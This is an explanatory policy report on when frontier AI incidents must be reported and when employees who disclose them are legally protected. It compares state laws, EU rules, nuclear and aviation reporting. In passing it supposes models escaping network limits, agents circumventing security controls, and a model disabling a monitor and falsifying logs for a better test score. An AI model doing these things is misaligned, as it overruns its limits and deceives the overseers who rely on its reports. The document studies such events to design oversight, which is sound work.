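# Which frontier AI safety incidents should trigger employee disclosure and legal protection

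## Company reports, employee disclosures and legal protection

A frontier AI safety incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI models causes harm, or comes close to it, through misuse, malfunction or behaviour that its makers did not intend. The company can report the incident to the authorities, usually because a law requires it to. Someone who works there can also pass the information on, inside or outside the company, which is called an employee disclosure (or whistleblowing). No American statute dealt specifically with either for frontier AI until California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed incident-reporting laws, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

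These laws apply to frontier developers. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, has heavier duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same two figures for Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note from July 2026, counts only a handful of models that large so far, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It adds that the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company has its offices.

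Much of what can go wrong at a frontier AI company goes wrong before the public has any contact with the model. Staff train it, test it for dangerous abilities and use it on internal projects, and the records stay on the company's own machines. Perhaps a dozen people will know of a failure in an internal test, all of them employees. Outsiders see what the company publishes, which has not been much. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers in which the average score was 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about what their models do once in use. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, point to further obstacles: the models are hard to understand even from close up, they change fast, and government agencies employ few people qualified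 to examine them.

Whether insiders would reveal such failures is harder to show. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding that whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This is encouraging but may not carry over to AI, because fraud is a familiar crime, while an AI danger may be new and the people who find it may disagree about how serious it is.

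Companies have reasons to keep failures quiet, some more legitimate than others. Disclosure can delay a launch, drive away customers or lead to a penalty. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that the prospect of fines deters reports that regulators would like to learn from. Even a legal duty to report may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues mention evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Secrecy is easier to justify when a detailed account of a failure could give a competitor valuable research, or help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that careless whistleblower laws could also help spread dangerous capabilities.

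### Three questions about one event

Different rules determine whether a company must report an event, whether an employee may disclose it, and whether the law forbids the company to punish an employee who does. People often confuse these questions. The duty to report falls on the company. An employee's freedom to disclose depends mostly on the contracts they have signed and on trade-secret law. Protection comes from whistleblower statutes, which forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits or any other harm an employer does to a worker because of a disclosure.

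A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. A large frontier developer in California is testing an unreleased model on routine programming tasks. The model should have no internet access, but someone has misconfigured the network, and the model copies its working files to a public website. Staff notice within the hour and take the files down. Nobody is hurt, and the model concealed nothing. The next morning, managers restart the tests without fixing the network because the release date is close. Two people object. One is a risk analyst whose job is to assess this sort of failure. The other is a database engineer who has no such duty but was the first to notice the traffic. The company's contracts allow all staff to contact public authorities.

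The company probably has no duty to report. SB 53 requires incident reports only for a "critical safety incident", and it lists four kinds. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and this model did not deceive anyone.

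Both employees may still tell the state's attorney general, since their contracts permit it, but only the analyst has a good chance of protection. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk can arise when a model evades its developer's control. But the analyst would also need reason to think that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and one folder of stray files may not be enough.

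The engineer has to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which is older and more general. It protects every employee, but only for reports of legal violations, and restarting a test on a badly configured network doesn't violate any law. The engineer can still disclose the incident, but neither statute would stop the company from firing them for it.

If the company had promised in its published safety framework to halt testing after any such escape, the restart would violate state law, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. As *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains, section 1102.5 would then protect any California employee who reasonably believes the violation occurred and reports it to a government agency. The engineer's legal position would therefore depend on a company document that they may never have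 read.

The difference between permission and protection also matters in real cases. OpenAI has stated that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues observe that this may not be a commitment not to punish employees who make them.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

Specialists do not agree on what to call an event like the stray files. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment, to the running of critical infrastructure, or to human rights and certain other legal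 rights. The stray files fit the OECD's definition of an AI hazard, which is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

Wei and Heim draw the line differently, defining a hazard as a condition of the system that exists before anything has happened. An incident is either an event that caused harm or a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. Under these definitions, the stray files are a near miss and therefore an incident. Wei and Heim do not present their wording as ready for use in law, and they note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

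The wider sense of "incident", which includes near misses, fits employee disclosure better. People outside the company may well find out for themselves once a model has hurt someone, but only staff can see near misses. California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower, although its deception category covers some events that harm nobody.

### Five elements of a whistleblower rule

Whistleblower laws vary widely, but each must specify whom it protects, what they may disclose, how sure they must be, who may receive the information, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates.

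Whistleblower protection usually covers employees, and the debate is over who else it should cover. Outside specialists do a large share of the testing of frontier models, some of them unpaid, and a developer can cut off their access at will. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to these testers and to contractors, board members, job applicants and former employees. Bommasani and colleagues recognize that broader coverage benefits accountability, but note that companies might need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements for each new group. Employees hired to find problems can also have trouble claiming protection, because an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was doing their job, not whistleblowing. Section 1102.5 expressly rules out that argument, but many other state laws do not.

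The main choice in deciding what workers may disclose is between violations of law and dangers, whether or not the dangers are illegal. Much of the debate about AI is about that choice. No serious proposal would protect every disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a law covered all disclosures about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them.

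The usual standard of certainty is reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch define as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. A worker who turns out to be wrong can therefore still have protection. This is important in AI, where a worker may have seen one alarming test result that no one can yet interpret. SB 53 uses "reasonable cause to believe" for disclosures to the authorities and to managers. For the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, it requires only good faith, which depends more on the worker's honesty than on the strength of the evidence.

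Employees can make disclosures to their employer, public authorities, or anyone else, including the press. American laws mostly protect disclosures to the first two. SB 53 protects covered employees who make disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over them, or other covered employees with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. A risk analyst who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law therefore falls outside the section's wording.

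Workers punished for a disclosure can typically sue or complain to an agency, and can win compensation or get their job back. Under SB 53, the worker must show that the disclosure was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can also issue temporary orders while the case runs. Without them, the worker may wait years for relief. Wilson and colleagues recount that a federal investigation into the complaint of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, took nearly four years, and that three more passed before lawyers took his testimony. At AI companies, compensation may also need to cover equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic in which equity makes up 44–57% of total pay, so a remedy that restored only lost salary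 would leave out about half of what the worker stood to lose.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for the private sector. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways, food, aviation and nuclear power, but not for AI. State laws protect some whistleblowers, though most of these laws cover only reports of legal violations. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states in which courts bar employers from dismissing workers for reasons that violate public policy. However, they also report that courts have required the worker to name a specific statute that the employer violated.

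That requirement does little damage in cases of fraud or dumped chemicals, because the conduct people worry about is already illegal, but in frontier AI it may be legal. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons after a little manipulation of its safeguards. The company releases it anyway. Before SB 53, a tester who reported this to the government had no protection under California's statute, which is among the stronger ones, unless the release happened to violate a law or regulation. It didn't help if the company had ignored its own safety policy, because breaking a company policy may not be illegal, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter that set off much of the present debate.

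The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An employee who needs to reveal confidential details to explain a danger that breaks no law cannot count on that immunity.

Some employees have tried to get around the problem through securities law. In a 2024 complaint about OpenAI, they argued that a company illegally misleads its investors if it fails to keep its public safety commitments. The argument may be sound, but Wilson and colleagues point out that staff of a company that had made no safety promises would have nothing to report on this basis, however dangerous its models.

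The obvious fix is to protect warnings about danger even when no law has been broken. Federal law has done this for government employees for decades, with a test of "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue for the same test in AI, and say that courts have not required the danger to be a looming catastrophe. They name New York as the only state where workers don't have to report a violation to be protected. Illinois appears to be another, because the Institute for Law & AI quotes very similar wording from its general whistleblower statute. Companies mainly worry that so broad a test would expose trade secrets. The institute suggests limiting protection, if necessary, to disclosures made to a designated government office that can keep them secure.

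SB 53 closes part of the gap by protecting some warnings about danger and by giving developers new duties, violations of which any employee can report. A considerable gap remains. The institute, writing about an earlier draft, imagined a model that gives terrorists excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in attacks. The enacted text in AGORA would not treat that assistance as a catastrophic risk either, even if hundreds of people could die, because its provision on help with weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

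## How to set a threshold for reporting

The stray files in the hypothetical case did not meet California's threshold for company reports, because they hurt nobody and the model had not deceived its developer. A different threshold would have covered them. A rule can require a report when harm has occurred, when harm nearly occurred, when someone has broken a law, when someone believes there is a danger, or when an event on a fixed list takes place. Most real rules combine these triggers. Wei and Heim, who compared incident reporting in nine American industries, consider it unclear which approach suits AI.

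### Five kinds of threshold

Harm is the usual trigger for mandatory reporting. Hospitals must tell state agencies about severe incidents, and airlines must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about certain accidents and collisions. A death is hard to hide and clearly matters. But a harm threshold misses most incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1. Companies can also dispute whether their model caused the harm, for instance when a criminal used it for only one part of an attack.

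A harm threshold works worst when the harm comes long after the failure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarizes SB 53 as requiring companies to report the loss of model weights only if someone is hurt as a result. If a criminal gang stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under this provision until that happened.

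A threshold based on lawbreaking covers cases that regulators can already act on. It misses dangers that no law covers, and it leaves the decision to the company's lawyers, who can often find a reading under which the company broke no law. A threshold based on violations works better when the rules are technical. American nuclear plants must report any operation prohibited by their Technical Specifications, which set detailed operating limits that an engineer can usually check. But frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company that wants few violations can write a vague one.

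Belief in a danger can trigger a report before anything has gone wrong, but in a company it is hard to say whose belief counts. Staff disagree, and managers who expect bad news can avoid asking. The threshold is easier to apply when the belief is about something that may already have happened than when it is a forecast. *Reporting requirements*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for uranium enrichment plants, requires a telephone call within one hour of discovering any incident in which someone has tried, or "is believed" to have tried, to steal nuclear material. Similar wording would work for attempted theft of model weights.

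A threshold based on a list of specific events leaves the least room for argument. An AI list might include an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) bypassing a security control, or an employee switching off a monitor during a run. System logs would settle most disputes about whether one of these events had happened. However, a list omits whatever its drafter did not foresee, and companies exploit its exceptions. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and Wei and Heim report that companies then did not disclose breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

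Near-miss thresholds catch the most incidents but are the easiest to dispute. Almost anything "could have" caused harm given enough bad luck, and a company can almost always point to some remaining safeguard that would have held. Car makers had similar disputes with the federal road safety agency when it was unclear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed, sent confusing answers, and denied that the problems were related to safety. One of them later voluntarily recalled cars for the same problems the agency had identified. A near-miss rule is therefore safer if it specifies which safeguard failures must be reported, regardless of how bad the outcome might have been.

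### Event lists at nuclear plants

The NRC has used such a list since 1980, when it required plants to report 12 types of significant event, each within one hour, according to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. Three later revisions separated emergencies from lesser events and gave the lesser ones different deadlines. The table summarizes the main entries, as of July 2026, from two federal regulations, the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*.

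| Deadline | What the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency; an authorized departure from the Technical Specifications |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the Technical Specifications require; unplanned use of emergency core cooling, or of the automatic shutdown system while the reactor is running; a safety matter on which the plant plans a news release or notifies another agency |
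| 8 hours | Seriously degraded safety barriers; an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety; an event that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job; transport of a contaminated person for treatment; major loss of emergency communications |
| 60 days | A written report on most of these events, with causes, safety consequences, corrective action and earlier similar events |

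Of the five kinds of threshold, only belief is missing here. An event counts if it "results or should have resulted" in emergency cooling, so a plant must report even if the safety system failed to start. The near-miss entry names specific functions, such as shutting down the reactor or controlling the release of radioactive material. A single broken component does not count if a working backup could have done the same job. The entry for unanalyzed conditions covers some problems that the drafters did not foresee. After the first call, the plant must also pass on any information about its behaviour "that is not understood". A similar requirement would be useful in an AI rule.

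There are also reporting tiers below and above those in the table. At the bottom, plants record weaknesses in their cybersecurity programmes on site within 24 hours, under a rule reproduced in Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 73.77*. At the top, the NRC reports "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. King's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026) explains that the agency, rather than the plant, determines which events are significant enough for this tier.

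These rules produce surprisingly few telephone calls. The NRC's figures work out to about 3.6 non-emergency notifications per reactor per year for 2000 to 2022, and 2.3 for 2017 to 2022 alone. The rules may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed broad changes to reactor licensing and oversight in September, and *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

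An AI authority could copy the structure of this system more easily than its contents. Engineers have studied large water-cooled reactors for decades and know which systems must not fail. Yet the NRC declined to apply its event counts to small and advanced reactors because the historical data might not fit them. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and a list written for one generation could miss the typical failures of the next. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan for this by making it possible to replace the measure behind a threshold as well as adjust the number.

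### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation requires reports of certain serious events and relies on voluntary reports for everything else. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1975, accepts voluntary reports of hazards and near misses. NASA runs it on behalf of the FAA and does not regulate airlines, so people don't have to report to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. Wei and Heim credit the system's success to these guarantees and to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry in its design. By 2023 it had received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year, including information that no other source had provided.

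The model does not always work in other industries. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA as administrator, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that it would suit AI much better. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details that others would need to learn from a failure. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A close relationship between regulator and industry has helped in aviation, but it could leave an AI regulator too friendly to the companies it supervises. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. An aviation report may describe a situation that thousands of people could have been in, but if only a dozen people know about a failed test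 at an AI company, removing the author's name will not hide who wrote the report.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the ratio of security events to harmful ones. A lab runs its agents a million times a month. An automated monitor flags 0.2% of the runs, or 2,000. Staff investigate these and find that in 2% of them, or 40, an agent did get around a security control. The monitor catches only 80% of such events, so it misses another 10, for a total of 50 a month. If one event in 300 causes harm, in line with the upper estimate for near misses above, the lab will have a harmful event about once every six months.

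Suppose also that an official needs half an hour to read a raw flag, four hours to assess a confirmed event and 40 hours to deal with a harmful one, and that one analyst works 160 hours a month.

| Threshold | Reports a month | Official hours a month | Events missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Every confirmed circumvention | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| Harm only | One every six months | About 7 | About 50 |

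The lowest threshold would occupy more than six analysts for a single lab, and 98% of what they read would be false alarms. They would learn of no more real events than they would with the middle threshold. The highest threshold would take almost no analyst time but miss nearly all real events. On these numbers, the middle threshold is clearly the best, and it would occupy one analyst.

The middle threshold has a weakness, however, because the company decides which flags are real. Suppose it wrongly dismisses 10 of the 40 real events each month, whether carelessly or deliberately. The authority receives 30 reports and cannot tell that there should have been 40. It could check by reading a random sample of 100 of the 1,970 dismissed flags each month, which would take 50 hours. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 10 is about 41% in a given month and about 96% over six months.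 If the company had to keep records of dismissed flags, the authority would therefore probably discover habitual wrongful dismissals within a year.

Only a better monitor, or a person who happens to notice something odd, will find the 10 events that this monitor never flags.

### Flooding and chilling

Companies object that low thresholds would flood the authorities with trivial reports. The nuclear industry has made this complaint for years, with some success. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced reporting of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to abolish all non-emergency notifications. The agency's staff offered a compromise in June 2024, when Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the commissioners to drop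 six types of report, including the one for events that could have disabled a safety system.

Dropping the six types would have removed about 2.6 of the 3.6 notifications per reactor per year, but it would have saved very little money. The NRC estimated a net benefit of about $8.1 million over the remaining life of all the reactors, before discounting, or less than $6,000 per reactor per year. One staff member formally objected that the change would reduce openness and leave the agency's resident inspectors to gather the missing information. Another proposed keeping several of the reports and giving plants longer to file them. All six types were still in the regulations in July 2026.

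Furstenau argued that the NRC would still hear about these events from its inspectors and from the 60-day written reports. California has no inspectors stationed at AI companies, so if it sets its threshold too high, it may never learn about the incidents that fall below it.

The objection that reports would flood the regulator holds for raw flags, as the invented example shows, but it is much weaker against a system with several tiers. NRC guidance reserves immediate reports for events that may require the agency to act at once or respond to public concern. An AI authority could likewise ask for a telephone call only when it might need to act within hours, such as after a theft of model weights. Companies could report confirmed circumventions in writing within days or weeks, filing one short report per cause because a single faulty setting may produce hundreds of flags. For everything else,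 they would send monthly totals and keep their records for inspection.

Reports in different tiers can also go to different readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses and dangerous capabilities to government, independent experts and other developers that also submit reports. Only government would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models.

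California has the beginnings of a tiered system. Through its reporting portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*, Cal OES invites confidential reports of critical safety incidents as well as periodic summaries of risk assessments. The state still has to decide how to sort incoming information about incidents, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Duplicate requirements may be as much of a problem as low thresholds. Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

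The other objection is that low thresholds would discourage internal testing. Developers look for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it, and a company that had to report every time it succeeded might try less hard. This is plausible because fear of liability and uncertainty about the law are among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents, and the same concerns could affect what they choose to investigate.

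The nuclear rules deal with a similar problem by exempting the activation of a safety system that "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence" during testing. An AI version would exempt an exercise in which a model attacks a dummy server as intended. If the model reached a real server, the company would have to report it because that was not part of the plan. The company would have to report the stray files for the same reason, even though the model published them during a test.

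If planned tests are exempt from incident reporting, a test showing that a model can help to design a pathogen would not count as an incident, because nothing went wrong with the test. Yet that result may be the most important thing the company learns all year, so findings of this kind belong in the periodic summaries. Wei and Heim describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should face no punishment. Extending that protection to companies would remove much of their incentive not to look for near misses. Penalties could then apply to companies that conceal an event.

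### A lower threshold for employees

Aviation has one reporting threshold for airlines and a much lower one for individuals, who may report a hazard in confidence long before it causes an accident. Frontier AI should do the same, mainly because employees are the best check on how their company classifies events.

Suppose the threshold for protecting employees were the same as the threshold for company reporting, and the company decided that an event fell just short. An employee who disagreed would be protected for disclosing it only if they could show they reasonably believed the company had got the law wrong. An employee who agreed would have no protection, even if it was the fifth such event that month and the pattern worried them more than any single case. Officials would learn least about borderline events, where a second opinion is most useful.

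A company can also be penalized for failing to report, so it is entitled to know fairly exactly what it must report. Protecting employees who report obliges nobody to disclose anything. If lawmakers set the threshold for protection too low, officials will read some reports that lead nowhere, but probably not many. In the invented lab, software produces 2,000 flags a month, whereas an employee has to decide to write and then go on working with the people the report concerns. If 20 employees wrote in every month and each report took four hours to assess, the work would take up half of one analyst's time.

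Employers reasonably worry that someone who expects to be fired could file a report first to make dismissal harder, that ordinary disagreements about research could turn into legal disputes, and that each disclosure might reveal trade secrets. Requiring a reasonable belief would deal with some of these cases. An employee who simply thinks the company should spend more on safety would not meet that requirement. The secure government office that the Institute for Law & AI suggests would protect trade secrets better than a higher threshold would. Some unfounded claims would still get through, and employers would have to spend money contesting them.

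The threshold for protecting employees can be low, but it must be clear, because they cannot ask a court in advance whether it will protect them. The law could protect disclosures about any event on a published list, including near misses, whether or not the company had to report it. For dangers not on the list, the law could protect employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger. The database engineer who noticed the stray files could then report the escape without working out whether the company had broken any law. The restart on the unrepaired network might not be on the list, in which case the engineer would need reasonable grounds for thinking it dangerous.

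## When a developer must report an incident today

Today's laws set a much higher threshold for company reports than a rule covering near misses would. California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws, which are not yet in force, copy California's definition of these incidents almost word for word. The European Union has different rules, with reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. It has been able to fine companies that break these rules since August 2026.

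### California's definition

*California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, either from someone accessing, changing or copying a model's weights without authorization or from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.

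One injured person is enough to meet either of the two categories that mention bodily injury. But the injury must result from the stolen weights or the loss of control, and a company may never learn what a thief did with its model.

The catastrophic-risk category is harder to meet. It requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public in much the same form do not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

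These conditions rule out some obvious candidates. If people steal model weights worth several billion dollars, the theft does not qualify, because the model itself did none of the three things. If a model hacks a hospital without human direction and causes $5 million in damage but hurts no one, that counts as a cyberattack, but the damage is far too small to qualify.

The statute is not entirely clear about how much harm this category requires. On a strict reading, the catastrophe itself must have happened. On a looser reading, it would be enough for a model to evade control and injure three people in circumstances that could have killed hundreds. The word "materialization" supports the strict reading, which a company's lawyers would presumably favour.

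Critics have focused on the requirement that harm actually occur. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that most of the listed incidents require injury or death first, although the catastrophic-risk category could also cover purely financial harm if it were large enough. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

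The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 define an incident slightly more broadly, to include property damage after a theft of model weights. This broader definition helps determine which employees the law covers, but it does not expand the company's duty to report.

The duty applies only to models above the 10^26 threshold, and compute used in any later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A model still in training may not be covered until its total passes the threshold. If a frontier developer's smaller model injures somebody, California encourages a report but does not require one.

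### The evaluation exclusion

The deception category applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". New York and Illinois use the same words. This exclusion is meant to avoid discouraging tests that deliberately provoke deception.

As worded, the exclusion applies only to the deception category, so if a model injures someone during a test, the company must still report a loss of control. The exclusion also covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". If a model disables a monitor and falsifies the log to get a better score during a coding test, the exclusion should not apply, because nobody designed that test to provoke deception.

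The rules are less clear when a deception test goes wrong. The nuclear rules exempt only events that are part of a planned sequence. SB 53's exclusion depends on what the evaluation was for, and its word "context" is vague. If a model in a deception test fools its testers in a way none of them planned, and then interferes with systems outside the test, the company can argue that all of this happened in the context of the evaluation. How far the exclusion should reach is now disputed.

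Deception outside a test must still meet the other conditions. The model has to deceive its developer, so fooling a customer's monitoring software is not enough. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. A false log entry that hides a skipped software test probably would not meet this standard, but a series of false entries that hid attempts to copy the model's own weights might. None of the three states defines "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control".

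### Deadlines and penalties in the three states

Under SB 53, a developer in California has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repetition, both of which American nuclear plants must do.

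If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. For example, if staff learn that a criminal is about to use stolen model weights in an attack that would kill several people, the rule probably does not apply until the theft has hurt someone.

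New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

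New York and Illinois both keep California's 24-hour rule and shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. In New York, the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses only the reasonable-belief test.

This difference could matter more than the number of days allowed for reporting. Managers who control when the company "discovers" an incident can delay the deadline by commissioning another review. Under a reasonable-belief test, the deadline can pass while the review is still going on.

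New York Governor Hochul had proposed the weaker rule, with a 15-day deadline and a report required only once an incident had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders persuaded her to accept the stricter version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

In all three states, the attorney general can sue for a penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. A company that has trained a frontier model and earns $400 million a year would break the law by concealing an incident, but it would not face a fine under any of the three acts.

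The penalties are small for the largest companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year. Hiding an incident could count as a second violation if it also breaches the company's own safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Even so, bad publicity and lawsuits by injured people are probably stronger reasons to comply than the penalty.

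All three laws would let a developer meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one. New York would still require the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports when it files them. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

### What New York's first version covered

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 had a much broader definition. She signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and the March version repealed the original text. The State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required a report of any "safety incident" within 72 hours. Known cases of critical harm qualified, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. So did four other kinds of event, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

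- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, accidental release, unauthorized access to or escape of a model's weights, or malicious use of them
- critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a model

No injury was required, so the theft of a dangerous model's weights would almost certainly have qualified. The first version also had no exclusion for evaluations, so a critical failure of a control during a test could have counted.

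The stray files in the earlier hypothetical would have been a borderline case for reporting. The model acted without being asked, and a network control failed. But one folder of harmless files is weak evidence that the risk of 100 people dying has increased. The case for reporting would have been stronger if managers had restarted the tests without repairing the network and the model had escaped again.

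A weakness of the broad definition was that "unauthorized use" could describe an employee who borrows a colleague's password. Whether an incident had to be reported therefore depended almost entirely on whether the evidence of increased risk was "demonstrable". The company would have decided that, and careful lawyers could easily have disagreed about it. The final law keeps a similar phrase but applies it only to one narrow kind of event, in which a model's deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

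The main argument for the change is that a company operating in all three states can train its staff on one definition. Cooley also considers a single compliance programme for New York and California feasible. This is a benefit, but the states could also have achieved it by agreeing on the broader definition. New York also gave up most of its penalties, which had been as high as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

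### The European Union's deadlines

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office (European Commission 2025, draft guidance). The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines for a first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*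 (2025), the infrastructure rule applies even if the company only reasonably suspects that a model caused the disruption.

The Code asks for much more information than the states do. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must analyse the root cause, set out the chain of events, and describe the corrective measures that the company has taken or recommends. Companies must keep their records for at least five years. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that evidence about an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time the company notices, so companies need to collect relevant information before anything goes wrong.

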